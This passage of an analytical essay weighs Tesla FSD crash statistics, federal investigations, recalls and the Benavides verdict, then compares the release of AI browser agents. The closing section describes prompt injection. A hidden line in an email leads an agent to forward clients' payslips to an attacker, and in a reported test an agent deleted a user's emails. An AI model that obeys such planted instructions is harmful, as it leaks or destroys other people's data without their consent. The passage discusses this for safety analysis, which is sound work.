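The difference falls to 49%, so FSD still had about half as many major collisions, close to the results of Koopman's comparison and the corrected national one. Tesla's critics shouldn't dismiss a difference this large just because the company's headline figure is much larger.

The results are less encouraging for bystanders because the difference was smallest on local streets, where a car may pass children and cyclists. FSD had 40% fewer major collisions there, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 55%. Its major collision rate there was five times its highway rate.

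Some or all of the remaining difference could come from where and when owners chose to use FSD, as in the earlier examples of selection bias. Tesla's dashboard does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and Tesla says its results are not "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". The FSD figures also come only from cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's computer, while Tesla describes no such limit for the manual group. The FSD cars may therefore be newer on average and have better automatic braking.

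Another complaint is that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA requires a report if it was on in the previous 30. The shorter limit could leave out a crash in which the driver took over and struggled for eight seconds first. But it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the FSD and manual crash rates. Tesla counted 382 major collisions with FSD in this period, and the manual rate on the same mix of roads would have produced about 750. To account for that gap, Tesla would have to have left out nearly as many crashes as it counted.

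European customers' results look better still. Webull, citing Reuters, reports 12 collisions with FSD and 627 with manual driving. Tesla said collisions were 4.1 times less likely per kilometre with FSD, but with only 12 FSD collisions, chance alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to eight.

Critics have read too much into the newest American crash counts. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026 in Teslas using driver assistance, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. But owners were driving about 2.5 times as many FSD miles a day in late April 2026 as they averaged in 2025, so most of the rise probably reflects more driving. The share of FSD miles driven off the highway also rose from 36% to 42%. The counts don't support Motorhead's headline that FSD has become less safe than humans.

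### Two earlier checks of Autopilot

When Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who studies automated driving, adjusted Tesla's Autopilot figures for road type and driver age, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over manual driving disappeared. Goodall has since said that FSD seems on the surface to be doing fairly well, but that he has "very little faith" in Tesla's numbers because of its past deceptions, according to The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*.

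In 2017 NHTSA reported that crashes had fallen by about 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. In 2019 the research firm Quality Control Systems checked the underlying data and found complete mileage records for only 5,714 of the cars. Among those cars, airbag deployments rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, an increase of 59%.

Both results concern older software that owners used mainly on highways, not today's FSD. Tesla had not published who was driving or where, so Goodall had to estimate both. The 5,714 cars with complete records may have differed from the rest, and comparing cars before and after an installation can't separate the software's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Still, these checks are a good reason to ask for the mileage data behind any new claim.

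### Two deaths outside the car

In November 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a woman in Arizona who had stopped to help at the scene of another crash. Of the four crashes that led NHTSA to investigate FSD in poor visibility, this was the only fatal one.

NHTSA (2024) asked Tesla for the speed at impact in each crash and the time since the last visibility alert. Its letter does not mention whether the driver in Arizona braked or steered, so we can't tell from it whether an attentive driver could have avoided the woman.

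Bad visibility affects human drivers too, so a driver without FSD might also have hit her. To learn whether FSD added to the danger, investigators would need to know how often Tesla drivers who aren't using it hit people in the same conditions.

Much more is public about the death of Martha Avila, 76, who was inside her home in Katy, Texas, when a car hit it on 19 June 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, published its first findings in July. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a Tesla Model 3 was travelling on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where the driver had to turn right. The car went straight on, left the road and crashed into the house at more than 70 mph. The crash happened in daylight, in clear weather and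 on a dry road.

The driver had engaged FSD, but the car's data showed that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, had already said this publicly, and added that the driver kept pressing the pedal after the crash (The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026)). The driver told police he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Police wrote in their report that he was not drunk. On 1 July prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, Covering Katy reports.

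These findings make it very unlikely that FSD set the car's speed at 70 mph, but they don't yet explain the whole crash. The Next Web reported that the NTSB blamed the driver, not FSD, but the NTSB says it is still determining the probable cause. It is also unclear whether the car should have responded to the pedal. Tesla lists protection against pressing the wrong pedal among its active safety features, and the NTSB hasn't said whether it worked.

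If the driver did pass out, he might have crashed in any car. FSD could also have kept driving safely and protected the people on that street if his foot had not moved. Counting this death simply as an FSD crash would be misleading, and so would leaving it out of a comparison meant to cover drivers and software together.

Other deaths outside the car are harder to assess because much less is public. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed the middle of a divided highway and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that killed a teacher and mother of five while it was turning left in Batavia. Tesla reported that driver assistance was on in both cases, but that does not establish who made the mistake or what the driver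 did.

In July 2026, Tesla reported 236 crashes with driver assistance on, four of them fatal (Lambert 2026, *Tesla's record month*). The count does not separate FSD from Autopilot. Owners drove 29 million FSD miles a day, so even if all four fatal crashes involved FSD, there was one about every 225 million miles. Americans had a road death about every 92 million miles in 2013. That comparison favours FSD, but it doesn't adjust for newer cars and easier roads, and it doesn't show how many of the dead were outside the Tesla.

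### How many people the cars pass

A very small risk can matter when a system passes billions of people. Tesla's customers had driven more than 3 billion city miles by February 2026 (Shaikh, 2026, *Tesla Reveals Supervised FSD Has Driven Over 8.2 Billion Miles*) and nearly 3.8 billion by May.

There is no good measurement of how many pedestrians and cyclists a car passes in a city mile. If we assume ten, the total by May was:

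3.8 billion miles × 10 people per mile = 38 billion passes

This total counts encounters, so the same person may be counted many times. The true average could easily be one encounter per mile in a quiet suburb or 100 in a busy centre, which would change the total to 3.8 billion or 380 billion. Assuming ten per mile, the May pace gives about 120 million encounters a day, with 42% of miles off the highway.

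Suppose FSD adds a one-in-a-billion chance of serious injury each time it passes someone. It would have seriously injured 38 extra people by May. Someone passed by ten such cars a day would face an added risk of about 1 in 270,000 a year, too small for them to notice. If FSD instead reduces the risk by one in a billion per pass, it would have spared 38 people who have no way of knowing they were spared.

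### How Waymo measures the danger

Waymo compares its driverless taxis with human drivers in the same cities, and adjusts for the roads and neighbourhoods the taxis use. It also compares crashes of the same type, such as airbag crashes with airbag crashes. Reuters notes that Waymo points out weaknesses in its data and publishes results with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals, while Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret.

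In a comparison by crash type covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers also found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than they would expect from human drivers over the same distance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) lists this comparison among earlier studies.

Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on a car's sensors. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers generally, and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars, so the age of ordinary cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims come mainly from people other than the insured, so the number of injury claims should be fairly close to the number of injured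 bystanders, though a taxi's own passengers may be able to claim too.

Waymo has a commercial interest in these results, and its staff did much of the work. The results are also not direct evidence about FSD, because Waymo's taxis have no supervising driver and operate only in chosen areas. But the studies show that a company can measure harm to bystanders, and that driverless software can be much safer for them than human drivers.

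### The data that would settle it

NHTSA has already asked Tesla for some of the necessary data. Its 2024 letter counted any impact with a pedestrian or cyclist that causes injury as a crash, so the victim would be included even if the car barely slowed. The letter covered crashes in poor visibility with FSD on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It also asked for the fleet's monthly mileage by driving mode. Extending the request to all conditions would provide much of the data needed.

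The public can't do the same calculation. In a June letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that federal crash reports don't include miles driven or the number of vehicles in use. They also wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds crash details as confidential business information. NHTSA says the reports are an early warning of defects and were never meant for ranking companies. That purpose is reasonable, but nobody outside Tesla can check the company's claims without the missing data.

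Besides the mileage, police and insurance records discussed earlier, a fair public comparison would need:

- for each crash, whether anyone outside the car was hurt, and whether they were on foot, on a bicycle or in another vehicle
- the software version, and how long before the crash FSD was last on
- what the driver did with the pedals and steering wheel
- miles with and without FSD for the same owners, sorted by time of day and weather as well
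- hospital records, to find injuries that Tesla's sensors missed

Even with these adjustments, owners might switch FSD off whenever a street looked difficult. Inviting owners at random, as in the trial described earlier, would deal with that problem better than any adjustment.

There is enough driving to measure injuries fairly quickly. Suppose human drivers injure three pedestrians or cyclists per 100 million city miles, and we want to detect a 50% increase with the same confidence as in that trial. Each group would have to drive about:

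7.84 × (3 + 4.5) / (4.5 − 3)² ≈ 26 units of 100 million miles, or 2.6 billion miles

At the May 2026 pace, FSD customers drive that distance on non-highway roads in about seven months. If deaths are a tenth as common as injuries, detecting the same increase in deaths would take about six years, and by then the software would have changed many times.

Near misses could provide an earlier warning. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that a team nicknamed the "trauma team" reviewed videos of cars nearly hitting pedestrians. Two recalled clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise people on a crossing. Reuters did not see the videos, and the employees could not say how common such events were. Tesla could count near misses per million city miles for each version of FSD and for manual driving. Independent researchers could then check a sample of the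 videos, with faces blurred, to see whether Tesla had sorted them fairly.

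## Whether recalls and lawsuits after release protect bystanders

Tesla did not need anyone's permission to release FSD in the United States. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no standard covers software that steers a car through a city. The authorities step in after release if the product proves dangerous. Bystanders therefore depend on how quickly officials notice a fault, and on what a court can do for anyone the car hurts before then.

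NHTSA can demand documents from a carmaker, and can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Carmakers usually agree to a recall before the agency orders one. According to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026), the agency starts with a preliminary evaluation and must upgrade that to an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall.

The NTSB investigates individual crashes in depth but can only make recommendations. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers stop drivers from using automated steering in conditions it wasn't designed for. Four years later Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, was still complaining that Tesla had not replied.

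States license drivers, and some of them regulate the testing of automated vehicles.

### Test or product?

California requires a permit to test an automated vehicle on its roads. The company must train its test drivers, show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and report collisions and disengagements. These requirements would have been useful to people near cars running the FSD beta. But they cover only Level 3 and above, and Tesla told the California DMV that FSD was Level 2.

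William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman disagreed in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* Their argument goes like this:

1. The SAE standard assigns a level according to what the maker designs a feature to do. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver has to watch it.
2. Tesla's website said it had designed the system for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That describes Level 4.
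3. California lets only a maker's employees, contractors or "designees" test such a vehicle, and a designee drives the maker's cars. Beta testers drove their own.
4. So the beta was not a test in the legal sense. It was a deployment, which needs a different permit, and Tesla had apparently not applied for one.

Widen and Koopman also found no clear statement in Tesla's letters to the DMV that the beta itself was Level 2. In one letter, Tesla said only that the "final release" would be Level 2. They thought Tesla could not deny that it was designing a self-driving car without admitting that the name was misleading.

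In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith agreed that FSD worked as driver assistance for the time being. But he argued that the same is true of every self-driving prototype with a safety driver. If that exempted a system from the law, California's rules for testing "with a driver" would apply to nobody. Smith thought the rules covered FSD because Tesla was trying to build an automated system and was using selected customers to develop it. Musk had said that internal checks could not cover every combination of hardware and conditions, "hence public beta".

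Smith's version of the argument has a stronger legal basis. Smith points out that Widen and Koopman rely on a sentence about prototypes from a later edition of the SAE standard than the one California's regulations cited. Smith relies mainly on the state's statute, which covers technology with the "capability" to drive without human monitoring, and argues that a car can have that capability before it can use it safely. The statute also lets a maker designate "other persons" as test drivers, so on this reading Tesla could have kept its customers as testers while following the testing rules.

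I would say Tesla's actions, and not only its hopes for the software, made the product a test, at least until November 2022, when Tesla opened it to every buyer. Tesla had named it "Full Self-Driving", labelled it a beta and picked the testers. Tesla does have a decent argument against letting a company's hopes decide which rules apply. Two makers could sell identical software, and only the more ambitious one would need a permit. A regulator can also check what a car does today much more easily than what its maker wants it to do in five years.

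Uber had made a similar argument in December 2016, when it said its prototypes needed no permit because a person had to monitor them. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. It was more lenient with Tesla. It accepted the Level 2 description at first, told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering, and did not go on to require a permit for customers' cars.

The state challenged the product's name instead. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had used "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" deceptively in its marketing. It delayed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's sales licence to give the company time to change its wording, and dropped the suspension in February 2026 after Tesla did so. Tesla then sued the DMV over the finding. Clearer names may remind owners to watch the road, which helps everyone nearby a little, but they don't provide the insurance or collision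 reports that a testing permit would have.

### Three recalls

Tesla filed the first of these recalls in January 2022, and it became public in February. Tesla removed rolling stops from 53,822 cars by wireless update. The recall changed nothing else in the programme, and a year later the beta had nearly seven times as many cars.

The second recall, in February 2023, covered all 362,758 of them. NHTSA had concluded that the beta could break traffic laws at junctions, for example by driving straight on from a turn-only lane or entering on a yellow light without enough caution, and could respond too slowly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall, and stopped adding cars to the beta for a matter of weeks until it had an update ready. This was the closest NHTSA came to halting the test.

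The third recall dealt with the driver. In December 2023, after the long investigation of Autopilot crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars to make the warnings more prominent, add checks on attention and suspend drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Weatherbed, in *Tesla's Autopilot is under investigation again following 'recall' software update*, reported in April 2024 that NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into whether this was enough, because cars with the update had crashed. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could switch it off. This is an odd way to protect bystanders, since the driver who most needs the stricter setting is probably the least likely to choose it.

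### The investigations

NHTSA doesn't always side with people who complain. In July 2026 it closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Drivers who worried that a Tesla might stop suddenly in front of them waited four years for that finding.

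The investigation of FSD in poor visibility has gone furthest. It covers the crash that killed a woman in Arizona on 28 November 2023, after which events moved slowly:

- On 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, Tesla reported it to NHTSA.
- The next day Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly.
- In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, based on four crashes.
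- In March 2026, with nine crashes on its list, it moved to an engineering analysis.
- In July 2026 it sent Tesla a second long set of questions, with answers due on 12 August.

When NHTSA upgraded the case, it reported that, by Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. The agency also thinks it may not know of every crash, because Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling had kept the company from identifying crashes consistently. The engineering analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million when the case opened, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

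NHTSA's July questions show how much a regulator can demand after release. Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone in 2021, and NHTSA asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". It asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each was accurate. Tesla had to say whether it intended to file a recall for any of its related updates and explain why if it did not.

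Pedestrians could not get answers to such questions, and an approval authority might not have known to ask them before there were crashes to study. But the agency asked them more than two and a half years after the death in Arizona, and its investigation is still open.

NHTSA opened its newer investigation, into traffic violations, in October 2025. It covered about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD ran a red light and collided with other vehicles, whose occupants were bystanders. Four of those six crashes caused injuries.

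The number of reports had risen to 80 by December, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The rise doesn't prove that FSD was getting worse, because 18 of the 22 additional reports were complaints, and publicity prompts people to complain. NHTSA asked Tesla to judge, for every crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The answers could show whether the owner or the software failed to protect the other driver. Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to respond, according to EVMagz, and NHTSA then extended the deadline by five weeks, according to LexisNexis' *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. In March, Electrek counted three concurrent federal investigations of FSD.

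Several of the incidents in this investigation happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla had already dealt with the problem there by the time NHTSA announced the case. That was quick, but repairing one junction doesn't show that FSD will stop at a similar one in another state. More troublingly, the reports include cars that drove straight on from turn-only lanes, which was one of the faults in the February 2023 recall. Tesla had largely rebuilt the software in between, so the old repair may have worked on the old version, but people at the junction were still exposed to the same mistake again.

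### What companies must report

NHTSA learns about many of these crashes through its Standing General Order, a 2021 rule that makes companies report certain crashes involving driver assistance. In June 2025, the agency loosened the order by extending the deadline for the most urgent reports from one day to five days after the company learns of the crash. For Level 2 systems, it also stopped requiring reports of crashes whose only serious result was that a car needed towing.

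A few extra days to report a crash make little difference to an investigation that lasts years. Losing the reports of milder crashes, in which a car was towed, matters more because those crashes are the early signs of a fault. Companies still have to report any crash in which the car strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, so the change weakens protection for those groups less than for people in other vehicles.

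Some of Tesla's reports were very late under either the older or the newer deadline. NHTSA began an audit with its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which lists more than 100 reports that Tesla might have delayed. One of the low-visibility crashes is on the list. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that, according to a newspaper, killed four people. Tesla blamed that crash on a drunk driver.

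A late report isn't necessarily a violation, because the deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash. NHTSA had early indications that faulty communication equipment in some cars had kept information from reaching Tesla, and it understood that the company was now searching its older data for crashes it had missed. This may fully explain the late reports. The rule still creates an awkward incentive, because a company that is slow to find its own crashes can report them late without breaking it.

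If Tesla fails to answer the audit questions properly, it faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the top daily rate, a single violation would take nearly 14 years to reach that maximum.

The public may learn very little even from a prompt report. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where a Tesla was standing still in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons. According to Lambert, Tesla also redacted its report on the death of Phillip Eastman, so outsiders can see that driver assistance was on when the car crossed the median but not why it crossed.

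In June 2026, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to fix several of these gaps, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They wanted companies to report the missing mileage and fleet figures, the type of road, and the method behind any public safety claim. They also wanted reports of dangerous events that don't end in a crash, such as passing a school bus with its stop arm out or blocking an ambulance. They asked why NHTSA accepts Tesla's redactions even though its own lawyers can reject confidentiality claims.

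The senators went a little too far when they wrote that NHTSA "lacks the data" to check companies' claims. The agency asked Tesla for monthly mileage in both of its open FSD investigations. In the traffic-violation case, it wanted those miles divided by whether FSD was on and whether the owner had bought it, subscribed or was on a free trial. If Tesla answered in full, the agency has much of what it needs for a proper comparison. The public doesn't have this data, and neither do researchers who might do the comparison sooner.

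Requiring reports of near misses would probably help bystanders most, because federal records currently don't show when a car narrowly misses a child. The rule would need to define a near miss carefully. Cars drive 29 million miles a day on FSD, so a loose definition could overwhelm the agency with reports of harmless events, while a narrow one would let the maker decide what counts.

### The Benavides verdict

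On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026) and other reports, the car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light, through a junction at about 62 mph, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

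Neither of them had any part in the decision to use Autopilot. Autopilot is an older Tesla system than the FSD beta, but they were in the same position as anyone standing near a beta car.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If $43 million is a third of the loss, the jury valued the full loss at about $130 million and held McGee responsible for the other two thirds.

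I think the division makes sense. McGee was looking for a phone while driving at 62 mph, which was unreasonable whatever the manual said. But Tesla had sold a system that would steer a distracted driver towards the end of a road. If Tesla had followed the NTSB's 2017 recommendation, Autopilot's steering would probably not have been available on that road.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page lists it as pending. Several groups filed arguments for Tesla on 9 July:

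- The Chamber and other business groups say the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.
- In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the foundation argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis, since the jury held the driver primarily responsible.
- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive part to three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports.

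The Chamber has a point about duties that nobody announced in advance, because a maker should be able to find out what the law requires before it builds the car. The same point supports written standards or approval before sale, which would give makers that information.

The foundation's argument is weaker. A company can bear a third of the blame for a crash and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, because the percentage measures its fault relative to the driver's and is little guide to how badly either of them behaved.

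The states' fallback would cost the plaintiffs a lot but leave a large award. Three times $43 million is $129 million, so the total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million. The states say that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. That is true of damages that exceed the harm a product does, but ordinary compensation can also fall well short of it. Suppose a fault will cause $60 million of harm to bystanders, courts put a third of the blame on the maker, and half of the victims win their cases. The maker expects to pay:

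$60 million × 1/3 × 1/2 = $10 million

The fault accounts for $20 million of the harm. If a repair costs $15 million and the maker would pay less than that in awards, it saves money by leaving the fault in place, even though the repair would prevent more harm than it costs. Doubling each award would remove that incentive.

By the same reasoning, the Benavides award, which is 5.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, would be about right if only 18% of comparable victims recovered anything. Nobody knows the real percentage, and courts base punitive damages mainly on how blameworthy the conduct was, not on this calculation. But the calculation shows why a multiple of three or more isn't absurd when few victims can afford to sue a carmaker.

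### What a lawsuit can do for a bystander

Bystanders have one advantage over owners in court because they never agreed to anything. If an owner sues, Tesla's lawyers can point out that the owner clicked through warnings and promised to supervise the car, but they can't tell a jury that a bystander such as Naibel Benavides accepted the risk.

A successful lawsuit compensates injured bystanders, which consent alone would not. It also leaves the decision to people who don't work for the company, and a trial makes public evidence that a regulator might have kept confidential. The prospect of paying damages should make the company more careful with everyone, including people who never learn about the test.

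A lawsuit can't give someone a choice beforehand. Asking for Benavides's consent would have told her that cars were using Autopilot on that road and let her refuse. The verdict came more than six years after her death, and the appeal is still pending. Liability also doesn't help people whom a car narrowly missed. A pedestrian who crossed the road in front of beta cars for four years, unharmed, generally has no claim. Tesla buyers who say the company misled them about self-driving, however, can sue as a group without having crashed, because they paid for something they didn't get. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla is trying to break up that group.

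Most cases also end without a public judgment. The daughter of Johna Story, the 71-year-old pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023, sued Tesla and the driver. The parties settled in June 2026 without disclosing the terms, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). A settlement spares a grieving family years of appeals, and they may well have been right to take it. But no jury has decided how much of the blame for Story's death belonged to FSD, so the case sets no precedent for other families.

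Politicians can also weaken this protection. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. It stalled in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can bring it back.

### The case for acting afterwards

The best argument for the American approach is that software is unusually easy to repair. In an ordinary recall, many owners never take the car to a garage, and the defect stays on the road for years. Tesla can change almost every car in its fleet within days, including those whose owners ignore the recall. Officials also get to study real failures instead of having to imagine them in advance. The Dutch authority examined FSD for 18 months and still approved a speed setting that it later had to cut back.

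The trouble is that the repair was never the slow part:

| Problem | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| False braking | First customer reports, October 2021 | Repair began | About a day |
| Rolling stops | First release, October 2020 | Recall, January 2022 | 15 months |
| Weak attention checks in Autopilot | NHTSA investigation, August 2021 | Recall, December 2023 | 28 months |
| Poor visibility | Death in Arizona, November 2023 | Still under investigation | 3 years so far |

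Tesla fixed the false braking in a day because customers hated it and the cause was clear. When a fault mainly endangers other people, or when Tesla doubts that it is a fault, everyone waits for NHTSA to act. Customers drove about 7 billion miles with FSD between the end of 2024 and May 2026, while the agency investigated whether the system could detect when its cameras were blinded.

Some of that delay is reasonable. Nine crashes in billions of miles is weak evidence, and if FSD prevents more crashes than it causes, a hasty recall could lead to more deaths. But NHTSA could still press Tesla for temporary limits while it investigates, such as making FSD hand back control earlier in fog or restoring the chime that Tesla removed. These limits would be a small inconvenience to owners, and Tesla could lift them by wireless update as soon as investigators were satisfied that the system was safe.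 If makers refused such requests, Congress could let the agency require the limits.

A second improvement would be to check for regressions, which are old faults that return in new versions. Good software teams keep a list of past faults and test each new version against it. Tesla often uses the term "regression" in its internal documents, and in July NHTSA asked how the company defines and measures it. The agency could also ask for the results of these tests before each major release, starting with the behaviours it has already made Tesla recall, including those in turn-only lanes. That would be far less work than approving every update.

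## Early-access AI agents and the people they affect

When an AI agent forwards a private email to a stranger, the person who wrote it may never find out. There is no damaged car, police report or victim who can call a lawyer, as there usually is when a Tesla hits someone.

An agent can affect outsiders because it works through its user's accounts. It can send a client the wrong invoice, publish a false accusation, cancel a booking that other people were counting on, or delete a folder that colleagues share. It can also pass on what people told its user in confidence. Sometimes the agent makes a mistake, and sometimes somebody has tricked it by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that it reads, which engineers call prompt injection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in November 2025 that "every webpage an agent visits is a potential vector for attack".

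### From one email to other people's data

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the announcement of the full release of its browser agent in 2026, mentions a short example. A user asks Claude to draft replies to some emails, and a hidden instruction in one of them makes it forward other emails to an attacker. Suppose this happens to an accountant whose inbox is full of clients' payslips:

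1. The accountant asks the agent to draft replies to the morning's email.
2. The agent opens a message from a stranger. It looks like an ordinary enquiry, but it also contains a line of white text on a white background, which the accountant can't see. The line asks for every message with a payslip attached to go to a certain address.
3. The model receives the accountant's request and the stranger's line as text, and has to work out which of them to follow. If it gets this wrong, it finds the payslips and forwards them.
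4. The agent goes back to drafting. The accountant later finds the replies waiting and has no particular reason to check the sent folder.
5. The clients hear nothing.

A filter on incoming text might catch the hidden line before the model acts on it. Software or the accountant might also stop the forwarding by checking outgoing actions. If both fail, probably only the attacker knows what has happened. The clients agreed to send their payslips to an accountant but, like the cyclist beside a beta car, not to be part of a test.

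Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which an early version of the agent deleted a user's emails without asking. Testers had sent it an email that seemed to come from the user's employer. The email asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was needed. New safeguards then stopped this particular attack.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic staged access

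OpenAI released its browser agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025 to American subscribers to Pro, its top plan for individuals. *Introducing Operator* (2025) described it as a research preview that would let the company "learn from our users and the broader ecosystem", with a release to cheaper plans to follow. The software was unfinished, and OpenAI reported that the model behind it completed 87% of tasks in one web-browsing test but only 38.1% in a test of general computer use. OpenAI built the agent into ChatGPT in July 2025.

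In August 2025, Anthropic began testing the agent with 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan, chosen from a waiting list. It asked for "trusted testers" who were comfortable with Claude acting for them. It opened the agent as a beta to all Max subscribers in November, and to everyone on a paid plan in 2026.

These stages look much like Tesla's, but Tesla's entry test measured how well the owner drove. Anthropic measured how often its own product failed and published the results, which is more useful to outsiders. It also said at the start that it wanted the failure rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release.

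### How often hidden instructions worked

For the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In a smaller set of browser-specific attacks, such as those using form fields that people can't see, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran all these tests in an "autonomous mode", in which Claude asks for fewer confirmations. Most pilot users had the added protection of more confirmations, provided they read what they were approving.

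Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without completely reliable protection could be a good idea. No one holds office workers to that standard, though they also fall for fake emails, but a trick that fools one clerk may not work on the next. An attacker who finds wording that fools one copy of an agent can send it to everyone who uses that agent, just as one software fault can affect thousands of cars at once.

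By 2026 the newest models resisted every attack in a test that Anthropic had first developed for the pilot, so Anthropic retired it and wrote a harder one, with attacks from professional security testers:

| Model | Protection | Attacks that succeeded in the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | None added | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
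| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | None added | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 | Current safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Current safeguards | 0.3% |

Anthropic's harder test shows a large improvement in less than a year, but it also makes the November 2025 release of the beta to all Max subscribers look riskier. About one in six of these attacks would have succeeded against Anthropic's newest model at the time, with the best safeguards. Those exact attacks may not have been in use then, but a determined attacker could have found similar ones.

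The zeros are good news but don't prove that the agent is immune. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of attacks. If there were 1,000 and none succeeded, that would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.3%, by the same calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and considered them all low in severity.

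A lower rate can still harm more people if many more people use the agent. Suppose each user's agent reads one real attack a year, and each inbox contains private messages from 200 people. The number of people whose messages an attacker could get would be:

Pilot: 1,000 users × 11.2% × 200 = 22,400 people

Wide release: 1,000,000 users × 0.3% × 200 = 600,000 people

The defences in this example are 37 times better, yet attackers reach 27 times as many people. The real figures could be much lower, because most of the current models in the test did better than 0.3%.

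### What the companies told testers

OpenAI warned users that Operator might make mistakes and told them they would stay in control. The agent was supposed to hand control to the user to enter passwords and payment details, and to ask before it placed an order or sent an email. On email and banking sites, the user had to watch it closely. Anthropic advised testers to start with websites they trusted, to think about what data Claude could see, and to avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information.

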